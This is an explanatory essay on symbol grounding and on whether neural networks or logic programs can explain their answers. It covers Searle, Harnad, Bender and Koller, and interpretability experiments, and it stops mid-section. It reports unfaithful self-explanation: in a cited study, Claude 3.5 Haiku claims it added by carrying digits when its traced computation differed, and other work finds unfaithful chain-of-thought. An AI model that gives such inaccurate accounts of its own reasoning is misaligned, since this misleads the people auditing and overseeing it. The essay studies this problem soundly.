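# Semantic Grounding in Neural Networks and the Case for Logic-Based Explanation

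## Neural networks, logic programs and what an explanation has to do

A symbol is grounded when something other than more symbols connects it to what it stands for. A child who has seen birds can connect the word "bird" to the animals, while a dictionary connects it only to other words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how a computer could ground its symbols, and the question now recurs in a dispute about how AI systems should explain their answers.

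Many of today's AI systems, including chatbots, are neural networks, which learn from examples and don't store a list of rules. Some critics argue that these networks don't understand what their words refer to, and so cannot explain their answers. Some of these critics prefer logic programs, which consist of written facts and if-then rules. A general procedure derives answers from these and gives a proof for each. Sceptics reply that people chose the names in the proof and decided to accept the rules, so the understanding still belongs to those people.

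### How a neural network computes

A neural network is in effect a very long arithmetic formula. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A unit with three inputs outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b), where f is the fixed function, the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. A network that classifies pictures takes the brightness of the pixels as input and outputs numbers, such as a score for "bird" and a score for "cat".

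Engineers design a neural network's layers, but a training program sets the weights, which usually start out random. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and works backwards through the layers to find how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. What the network learns is stored in the weights, not as explicit rules such as "if it has feathers, it is a bird".

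Harnad draws on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A thermostat switches the furnace on below 70 degrees, and an observer can describe it by that rule, but the rule is not written anywhere in the device. Harnad likens neural networks to the thermostat. An observer can interpret parts of a network's behaviour, but its connections cannot be separated and recombined like the parts of a written rule.

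A language model is a neural network trained on text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this for each token in the answer. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and the remaining layers process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

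The arithmetic does have structure. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced part of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, while it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity associated with Texas on the way to "Austin". When they suppressed it and switched on the activity associated with California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model had gone through an intermediate step, but nobody had written that step down, so the researchers had to discover it by experiment. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a companion article for general readers, Anthropic estimated that such work takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words.

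### A logic program in four lines

A logic program can be small enough to check by hand. This one is a variant of a stock example in the field:

```
bird(tweety).
penguin(pengu).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The lines about `tweety` and `pengu` are facts, which state that Tweety is a bird and Pengu is a penguin. The other lines are rules. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X is a variable that can stand for any individual. The predicates `bird`, `penguin`, `flies` and `ab` name properties, and `ab` is short for "abnormal". Under these rules, a thing flies if it is a bird and is not abnormal, and a thing is abnormal if it is a penguin. According to *Negation in the Head of CP-logic Rules* (2013), an abnormality predicate like this is the typical way to write a default, a rule that holds unless something blocks it.

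A logic program runs only when someone poses a query, such as `?- flies(tweety).` The same procedure answers queries about birds, tax law or train connections. It is called backward chaining because it starts from the query and works back towards the facts. Worked by hand, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The goal is `flies(tweety)`. Only the rule for `flies` can deliver it. With X replaced by `tweety`, that rule leaves two goals to prove, `bird(tweety)` and `not ab(tweety)`.
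2. `bird(tweety)` is a fact, so that goal succeeds.
3. To settle `not ab(tweety)`, the procedure tries to prove `ab(tweety)`. The rule for `ab` would give it if `penguin(tweety)` held. No fact states this and no rule leads to it, so the attempt fails.
4. Because `ab(tweety)` has no proof, `not ab(tweety)` counts as true, and `flies(tweety)` follows.

The record of this search is the proof tree:

```
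flies(tweety)
    bird(tweety)        a fact
    not ab(tweety)      no proof of ab(tweety),
                        because no proof of penguin(tweety)
```

The word `not` expresses failure to prove. *Programming in Alma-0, or Imperative and Declarative Programming Reconciled* defines it by a rule that lets us conclude the negation of a statement when we cannot prove the statement. We can therefore conclude that Tweety is not abnormal because the program gives no proof that he is, even though it contains no information that he is a normal bird. People read train timetables the same way. They conclude that there is no 9.15 train because none is listed, which is sound only if the timetable is complete. New facts can also overturn such a conclusion. If we add the fact `penguin(tweety)`, the query `flies(tweety)` fails, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never takes away an old conclusion.

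The query `?- flies(pengu).` correctly returns no, because the search fails at `bird(pengu)`. The program has no rule saying that penguins are birds, and the exception for penguins plays no part in the answer. The version in *Programming in Alma-0, or Imperative and Declarative Programming Reconciled* includes the missing rule, `bird(X) :- penguin(X)`. With that rule, `bird(pengu)` and `ab(pengu)` both succeed, and the query still fails, but now because Pengu is abnormal.

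Logic programmers call replacing X with `tweety` "grounding", or instantiation, which is unrelated to symbol grounding. The term is most common in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that handles defaults, exceptions and several alternative consistent solutions. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* that most ASP systems replace all variables with their possible values before they start solving. Their own system, s(CASP), works backwards from the query and skips this phase. In the bird program, instantiation turns the two rules into four rules without variables, two about `tweety` and two about `pengu`, but it doesn't connect either name to an actual bird.

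### Faithful, plausible and intelligible explanations

Most of the literature takes its terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the system's output. They treat readability as a separate quality. An explanation is intelligible in this sense if its reader can follow it, and a faithful explanation can easily fail to be. For example, a printout of every multiplication in a language model would be complete, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the output.

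An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as a simple addition problem shows. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the researchers' trace of the computation showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95. The researchers think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

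The trace comes from a more readable stand-in that captures the original network imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They do test what they find in the stand-in by intervening in the original model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* provides some independent support. In it, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other language models represent numbers as a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, in what they call the "Clock" algorithm. The details differ from the Claude case, but this isn't the method taught in school either.

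Arithmetic is a narrow example, and the wider evidence on language models' accounts of themselves is mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded questions that were not designed to trick the model. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better but still sometimes reasoned unfaithfully. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

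That is real information about the model, but it's possible to predict an output without knowing how the model produced it. Anyone who believed the story that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict every sum Claude gets right. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which a simpler model gives the same output as the model it is supposed to explain, has the same limitation. The school method of addition would have perfect fidelity to a network that always adds correctly, however the network computes its sums.

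Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking people to judge explanations therefore measures plausibility. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and would like faithfulness to be measured in degrees instead of as a yes or no. They warn against assuming a system's "inherent interpretability", because somebody has to verify that claim. This applies to logic programs too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies whose results can vary across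 tasks and models.

### Steps, reference and warrant

Someone who asks for an explanation of the answer `flies(tweety)` may want to know which steps led to it, what its terms refer to, or why they should accept the rules used to derive it. A system can answer one of these questions while failing to answer the others.

The proof tree gives the steps behind the answer, a fact and a failed search, and a reader can check each against the program. It can also expose a mistake in the program when the answer is right. For example, the search for `flies(pengu)` fails at `bird(pengu)`, which shows that the program's author forgot to include penguins among the birds.

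For reference, a change of names is instructive. Write `p` for `bird`, `q` for `penguin`, `r` for `flies`, `s` for `ab`, `a` for `tweety` and `b` for `pengu`:

```
p(a).
q(b).
r(X) :- p(X), not s(X).
s(X) :- q(X).
```

The query `r(a)` succeeds by the same steps that proved `flies(tweety)`. The procedure checks whether names match, so any names will work as long as they stay distinct. A reader knows the original program is about birds because they know English. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad originally aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, which includes programs like this one, while the philosopher John Searle aimed his Chinese Room at neural networks as well. Searle's thought experiment is about answering Chinese messages by rule without knowing Chinese. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the difficulty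 to both text and formal logic. Switching from a language model to a logic program therefore does not by itself connect any word to the world.

Warrant concerns the rules themselves. If we add an ostrich to the program as `bird(ozzy)`, `flies(ozzy)` comes out true. The proof has no gap, but the rule for `ab` mentions only penguins, and someone who doesn't already know that ostriches can't fly won't learn from the proof that the rule is incomplete. Faithfulness doesn't help, because an explanation can faithfully report reasoning from a bad rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that a language model's explanation can likewise accurately reflect the reasoning behind a wrong prediction.

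The warrant for a rule can also come from examples instead of a human author. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) presents FOLD, an algorithm that learns rules of this form from examples. Its input includes two birds that fly, `tweety` and `et`, and two animals that don't, the penguin `polly` and `kitty`, which is not a bird. FOLD first picks "birds fly" as the most informative rule. That rule wrongly covers `polly`, so FOLD then learns an exception for penguins. The result is the same pair of rules as in the bird program, apart from small differences in the names (`fly` for `flies`, `ab0` for `ab`). In this toy case, the four animals and some background knowledge provide the warrant for the rules.

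Claude's explanation of its sum meets only some of these demands. Claude described carrying the 1, which misreports the steps it took. The explanation still gives the reader a good reason to accept 95, because the school method is valid and anyone can work through it with a pencil. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it misleads an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave on other problems.

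The dispute over logic-based explanation is about which of the three demands a system meets. Critics of neural networks argue that they fail on reference and also on steps, because a network's explanation of itself may describe a computation that never took place. These critics propose the proof tree instead. Sceptics can accept that the tree gives the steps, but they ask where the reference and the warrant come from. In the four-line program, both come from whoever wrote it and whoever reads it.

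## The case that neural networks produce text without understanding it

Decades before today's large language models, Searle (1980) made the best-known argument that a computer could answer every question correctly and understand none of them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he directed it at a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this claim "strong AI" and argued against it, but he did not object to the weaker claim that computers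 are useful tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters, which he recognises only by their shapes, and he uses the rule book to choose which characters to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call what he returns answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside both sets of answers are equally good. He understands the English stories, knowing for instance that one is about a hamburger, but he produces the Chinese answers without knowing what any of the characters mean.

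Searle later set out the argument in numbered steps. *Chinese Room Argument* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his 1990 version, which appears below in slightly plainer words.

1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
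4. Therefore running a program does not amount to having a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The first premise describes what a program is, and few people would deny the second. The room is meant to support the third, since the man has everything a program could give him and still understands no Chinese.

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. But according to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and others argue that running the program might create a second mind, distinct from the man's. If someone asks in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the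 answer won't describe the man's breakfast. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether anything else in the arrangement understands it.

Even if this objection is right, rules for matching shapes do not by themselves determine what the shapes refer to. The bird program with its names changed illustrates this without appealing to anyone's inner life. The rest of the case against language models depends only on this more modest claim.

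Another objection is that a computer could understand words if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man wouldn't know that they came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between the word "hamburger" and a hamburger, but it doesn't follow that every kind of link is wrong.

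Neural networks came into the dispute in 1990, when the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but not about brain-like networks. Searle responded by replacing the room with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each carrying out a small part of the work. He thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese. The Churchlands answered that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Searle offers little here besides his intuition, and intuitions about crowds are a poor guide to what a very large network can do.

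### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990) asked what would have to be added to symbols for them to have meaning. He considered someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more definitions, but a codebreaker might still make progress, because codebreakers already speak a language and know the sort of things people write about. Someone learning a first language from the dictionary alone would have nothing outside it to connect any entry to. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic AI was in this position.

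Harnad's remedy was to connect a small stock of basic symbols to the senses and build the others from them. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a striped horse". He proposed using neural networks for the first part, learning to recognise the categories in sensory input.

Searle and Harnad therefore first aimed their arguments at systems that follow explicit rules for symbols. Schank's program was such a system, and so is any logic program. Searle claimed from the start that his conclusion held for every program, but his example was a rule book. Harnad regarded networks as part of the solution, but he meant networks that receive sensory input. Language models are trained mainly on text, so whether his problem applies to them is a separate question.

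### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a neural network trained only on text cannot learn to understand it. Their argument depends on how they define three terms. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with those forms, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window open. Meaning is the relation between form and intent. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent i from e.

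Under these definitions, a body of text contains only the first half of each pair. Learning meaning from it would be like learning French from a French–English dictionary with the English column cut out. The text does contain a lot of information about how expressions relate to one another. Linguists have long held that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces how language models represent words to this idea. A learner could discover from text that "coconut" and "mango" are used in similar ways without ever encountering either fruit.

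*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells a story that Bender and Koller use to illustrate the argument. Two people are stranded on separate islands and communicate through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. This works for small talk. But when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus cannot give useful help because it has no experience of the world the messages are about. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

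The story combines a claim about understanding with a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away. The prediction applies poorly to language models. The octopus learned only from two people's messages, whereas a language model's training text includes advice from many people who know about bears, which is enough for the model to give sensible advice about them. The strongest version of the argument therefore keeps only the claim about understanding. In that version, the quality of a model's answers about bears is not evidence for or against understanding, so better models cannot refute the argument, but no test of their answers could support it either.

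### How much meaning text can determine

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model only on Java code, with no record of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it for a program's output. But real code contains clues about what it does, because programmers often include assertions, such as a line stating that two expressions have the same value.

In the 2021 paper *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith worked out how much a learner could recover from such clues. Their learner never sees the value of any expression. It can only query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answers are always true. Its task is to give every expression a representation that lets a second procedure make the same comparison without queries.

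The learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Given an expression, it can go through all possible expressions in a fixed order and choose the first one with the same value. The search always ends, because it reaches the original expression at the latest. In simple arithmetic, `2 + 2`, `7 - 3` and `4` would all get the same representation.

The task can become impossible if the value of an expression depends on its context, just as the value of `x + 1` depends on what the program has stored in `x`. The learner has to settle on a representation after a finite number of questions, but there are infinitely many contexts. Two languages could give the same answers to all of those questions and still differ in a context the learner hasn't asked about. Merrill and his co-authors prove that for some classes of such languages no algorithm can succeed.

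Some of the proof's assumptions favour the learner. It gets truthful answers to every question, which no real collection of text provides, because people make mistakes, lie, and seldom state what everyone already knows. Other assumptions work against the learner. It must be right about every expression in every language of the class, so it would fail even if it handled nearly every sentence anyone will ever write. It also gets only one kind of clue, while ordinary text contains many. The proof therefore shows that this kind of evidence can't guarantee complete success, but it doesn't show how much meaning a language model learns.

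The positive half of the result also falls short of grounding. A learner may know that `2 + 2` and `4` have the same value without knowing what that value is. In Harnad's terms, it has learned which dictionary entries are synonyms.

### Living off other people's grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that language models can produce so much true text without grounding because they work with text written by people who had already solved the symbol grounding problem. In their view, the models circumvent the problem rather than solve it. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow, or have learned about it from others who have. Their sentences fit together in ways that reflect the world, and a model can reproduce that fit without any contact with snow. On this account, the model learns that people write "Paris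 is the capital of France", and a reader takes its output as a claim about Paris.

Floridi and colleagues express this as two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. In the first, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. In the second, the person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets that. For a question h, call the resulting sets of claims P_human(h) and P_AI(h). The model is sound on that question if

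P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it leads the reader to no claim that the reliable texts would not support. Any additional claim counts as a hallucination. For example, an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that the airline's policy did not contain. The criterion would count this as a failure even if the chatbot had stated the real rule as well.

The benchmark is what people could conclude from the chosen texts, which may differ from the truth. A model that repeats an error in the texts is still sound. A customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna fails if it gives correct advice on writing Python code, because Klarna's own material says nothing about Python. The criterion measures how well a model stays within its sources. A system with no grounding at all could meet it, as Floridi and colleagues intend.

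They apply the same analysis to models that process images, control robots or use software tools. They consider a photograph a richer kind of text, not contact with the world, because it is a representation that people made with a device. Van Duijn and colleagues are less sure about models that act. A model that deletes a file and then cannot open it has learned something about the word "delete" from what happened to the file, and they think this weakens the premise of the octopus story. They add that such feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its weights only if someone uses it for further training.

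The formal apparatus does not prove the claim about grounding. Floridi and colleagues draw an arrow for experience from people to the world but none for the model, then cite the absence of the arrow they left out as a formal demonstration that the model lacks access. Their claim therefore depends on their argument that a camera delivers representations while an eye delivers experience. That argument is hard to defend without an account of the difference, since the eye also turns light into signals. They acknowledge that it remains contentious whether a sufficiently rich connection through sensors and movement could count as grounding. Other philosophers reply that words can refer without any such connection, and some experimenters report finding grounded structure inside the models.

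The argument explains well how a system without grounding could be so useful. It also explains why good answers are weak evidence of grounding, since the people who wrote the training text could be responsible for the answers' quality.

### From missing grounding to missing explanation

Even if all of this is correct and language models don't understand what their words refer to, it doesn't follow that they can't explain their answers.

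If someone asked the man in the Chinese room, in English, how he arrived at his last answer, he could open the rule book and point to each rule he applied and each character he wrote as a result. His account would be complete and, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, faithful, but he could not say what the answer was about. Alan Turing created a similar case in the 1940s when he wrote a "paper machine", a chess program made up of instructions for a person to carry out by hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this person could write down a move such as "N–QB7" without knowing that it had anything to do with chess. The person could also provide a full record of the calculation that led to the move.

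Both of these people understand the instructions, but a system can report its steps without understanding any language. The bird program with its names changed does this when it prints the proof tree for `r(a)`. A system needs a record that the computation itself produces, but it doesn't need to know what the symbols in that record stand for.

Grounding doesn't guarantee such a report either. When the man in the room answers the English question, he can say that the customer didn't eat the hamburger because it was burned and the customer left angry. This is a good reason, and he knows what every word in it refers to. However, he can't list the processes in his brain that produced the answer. When he answers in Chinese, he can list the steps he followed but can't give reasons for the answer.

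The conclusion that a model without grounding cannot explain itself therefore needs another premise. Floridi and colleagues offer a possible one, although they use it to argue about meaning. They follow the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who hold that understanding a concept includes being able to give and ask for reasons, and to make commitments and answer for them. If explaining means giving reasons in this sense, a language model cannot do it, however accurately it records its steps. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, since it made no sense to hold the chatbot responsible. But the premise also rules out logic programs, because nobody can hold a proof tree responsible either, so a critic who wants to replace neural networks with logic programs cannot rely on it.

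A more useful premise is that a model's account of its own reasoning is just more generated text, which may have no connection to the computation it describes. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it adds is an example. If true in general, this premise would support the critics' conclusion, but it concerns how a report relates to a computation, not how a word relates to the world. A robot could ground every noun it uses and still give a false account of how it adds. Van Duijn and colleagues accordingly treat a model's knowledge of itself as a separate topic from its understanding of language. They describe the behavioural evidence as growing and the evidence from inside the models as sparse.

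The premise a critic needs depends on what the critic wants explained. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus, who favour systems that reason in logic, ask that an AI be able to recount the reasoning behind its answers. A language model fails to do this when its account doesn't match its computation, whether or not its words are grounded. The arguments of Searle and Harnad are directly relevant to the question of what the words in an answer refer to, but they were first made about programs that follow written rules.

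## The case that language models have some grounded meaning

Harnad's problem was about symbols, whereas a language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each token enters the network as a vector, and training moves the vectors of words with similar uses close together. A list of numbers has no more obvious connection to dogs than an entry in a dictionary that nobody can read. But in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a network trained only on text can have internal states that are about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them.

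### Five connections called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish at least five connections that researchers call "grounding". For a system's internal representation of the word "dog", these connections are as follows.

- Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations that come from the senses or from movement, such as a stored image of a dog.
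- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by "dog".
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because other kinds of grounding connect representations only to other representations. For example, two speakers can agree on what they mean only if their own thoughts are already about something. Consulting a database doesn't solve the problem either, because its entries are also representations. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by consulting medical rules, but those rules consisted of symbols. A logic program that looks up `bird(tweety)` also connects symbols only to other symbols.

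Any number of vocabularies could have coherent relations among their words, so something outside the words has to explain why a speaker has one that fits the actual world.

Harnad himself proposed sensorimotor grounding as the remedy, so rejecting it takes more argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine engineers fitting millions of people with implants that record everything they see, hear and do from birth, then training a network to predict the next few seconds of each recording. The network would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But it would learn only from recordings of people's lives, much as a language model learns from people's writing. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference of degree.

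### How text could connect a model to the world

The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, from February 2026, sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing, and it must have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke has no such function, so smoke without fire is not an error. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. If one fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene. The historical condition is meant to allow for such errors, because a state that can't be wrong about the world doesn't represent it.

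Text can meet the condition about information through the people who wrote it. Floridi and colleagues take this dependence to mean that models only circumvent the grounding problem, but many of our own links to things also run through other people. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, who may also have learned about it secondhand, yet what they say is still about uranium. On this view, the model is one more link in a chain of testimony. The comparison is limited because a text-only model has no first-hand experience, whereas someone who reads about uranium has already encountered metal and heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this as a substantial difference between models and living things.

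The condition about history is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and a training program adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This process preserves internal states that help produce true answers. A false statement about Paris then counts as a failure, because success at the task depends on what Paris is actually like.

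If this is right, cameras and limbs are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that passes commands to a robot's separate controller gains no grounding from the robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, because their training connects what the robot sees and how it moves with whether it succeeds. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot complete tasks.

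None of this is a claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such grounding matters a good deal to the dispute about explanation, because critics charged that the words in a model's answer refer to things only because a reader takes them to. That charge could be false even if the model doesn't understand its answer.

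### Whose contact with the world?

Theories of this kind gained support from examples involving animals. A frog's eye contains cells that respond to flies, and frogs whose cells misfired went hungry. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that nothing comparable happens to a language model. A rater reads some text, compares it with what she believes and gives it a score, and only the score reaches the model. So although the rater has contact with the world, training selects for text that satisfies her.

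The objection is strongest where raters are wrong. If most of them believe a popular myth, training rewards the model for repeating it. One could therefore describe the model's job as stating the truth or as stating what raters believe, and its training history fits the second description at least as well. A similar problem arises for frogs, which snap at small pellets as well as flies. A frog's evolutionary history fits "detect flies" about as well as "detect small dark moving things". The ambiguity is a problem for the theory in general, so it can't show that language models in particular fail to refer. In some fields, such as programming, developers can also reward a model without asking raters, by running its code and checking whether it passes tests.

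Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. "Outside" soon comes to mean a deadly vacuum to them, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. The example shows that the model's states don't update by themselves when the world changes, but it doesn't show that those states are about nothing. Someone who left Warsaw decades ago may have many outdated beliefs that are still about Warsaw.

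### Meaning as relations inside the network

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. This view explains how "unicorn" can mean something although there are no unicorns to refer to. To find out whether a model has this kind of meaning, one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Knowing that it learned from text by predicting tokens isn't enough to tell.

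*The Vector Grounding Problem* collects evidence that these relations often match relations in the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, some colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them, and asked for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests that its representations of colour words are arranged roughly as the colours are. Other researchers compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a linear mapping could translate between their internal spaces. The match improved as the models got larger.

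However, a match of structure is easy to find. If one turns all the colours on an idealised colour wheel by a third of a circle, every neighbour is still a neighbour. The similarities are unchanged, so a learner can't use them to work out which colour is red. Another of Patel and Pavlick's experiments illustrates this, although they designed it for a different purpose. They drew small grids out of text characters, showed GPT-3 a few positions labelled with directions, and tested it on the rest. The largest version could also do this when they had rotated the grid. If the same model can fit its direction words to either orientation, then the labelled examples in the prompt determined which way was north, and the relations among the words did not.

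Cojocariu similarly points out that an AI-generated image of a cat can have the same structure as a photograph of one without depicting an actual cat. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure is not enough for reference, which is why they add their conditions about information and history.

They do allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose logical relations may capture their full meaning. The comma and the `:-` sign in the bird program are examples. A network or a logic program could have the full meaning of "and" without any connection between `bird` and birds.

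*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) tries to bring the two approaches together. Rhee, a physicist, thinks philosophers have relied too much on the picture of a word hooking onto an object. We can't inspect the hooks in other people's heads, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can answer questions about it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls this kind of structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences and practices a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model has only the traces these profiles leave in text. Training turns those traces into numerical relations that are spread over many weights and reactivated as the context requires.

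This clarifies what a model would need inside it to use a name correctly. Some philosophers hold that a name in a model's output refers to Napoleon simply because its use descends from earlier uses that did. Rhee accepts this descent but observes that it doesn't explain how a model selects the right Paris in a given sentence. The profile does explain this, but it explains reference itself less well, because a profile made of relations among words is open to the colour-wheel objection. Rhee relies on the text's causal history to connect the name to the world, and calls the resulting reference derivative.

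### Experiments on what networks represent

Experimenters often look for such structure with a probe, a small separate model trained to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues addressed this problem in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), which introduced Othello-GPT. They trained a small transformer to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello, in which each token names the square where a player puts a disc. They gave the network neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost every time, and probes could decode the state of each square from its activity. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probes decoded a different board state. The network's predictions changed to moves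 that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the information about the board to predict moves.

Later work has both simplified and qualified this result. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that much simpler probes work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly all the time, even though the street map implied by its answers was incoherent and contained streets that couldn't exist. It performed poorly when it had to handle detours.

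Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively cite board games as a case in which predicting text may be enough for reference. The experiments with altered boards answer the objection that the model doesn't use its internal structure. They don't answer the colour-wheel objection, because the same internal grid would also fit a mirror image of the board. This may matter little in Othello, where there isn't much more to a square than its place in the game, but it may matter more for a word like "dog", because there is much more to a dog than how the word relates to other words.

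### Two tokens for one book

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on symbol grounding in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening in the room. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. When a note says that a child takes a book and the child then talks about a book, the network receives two different code numbers for "book" and has to learn the connection between them.

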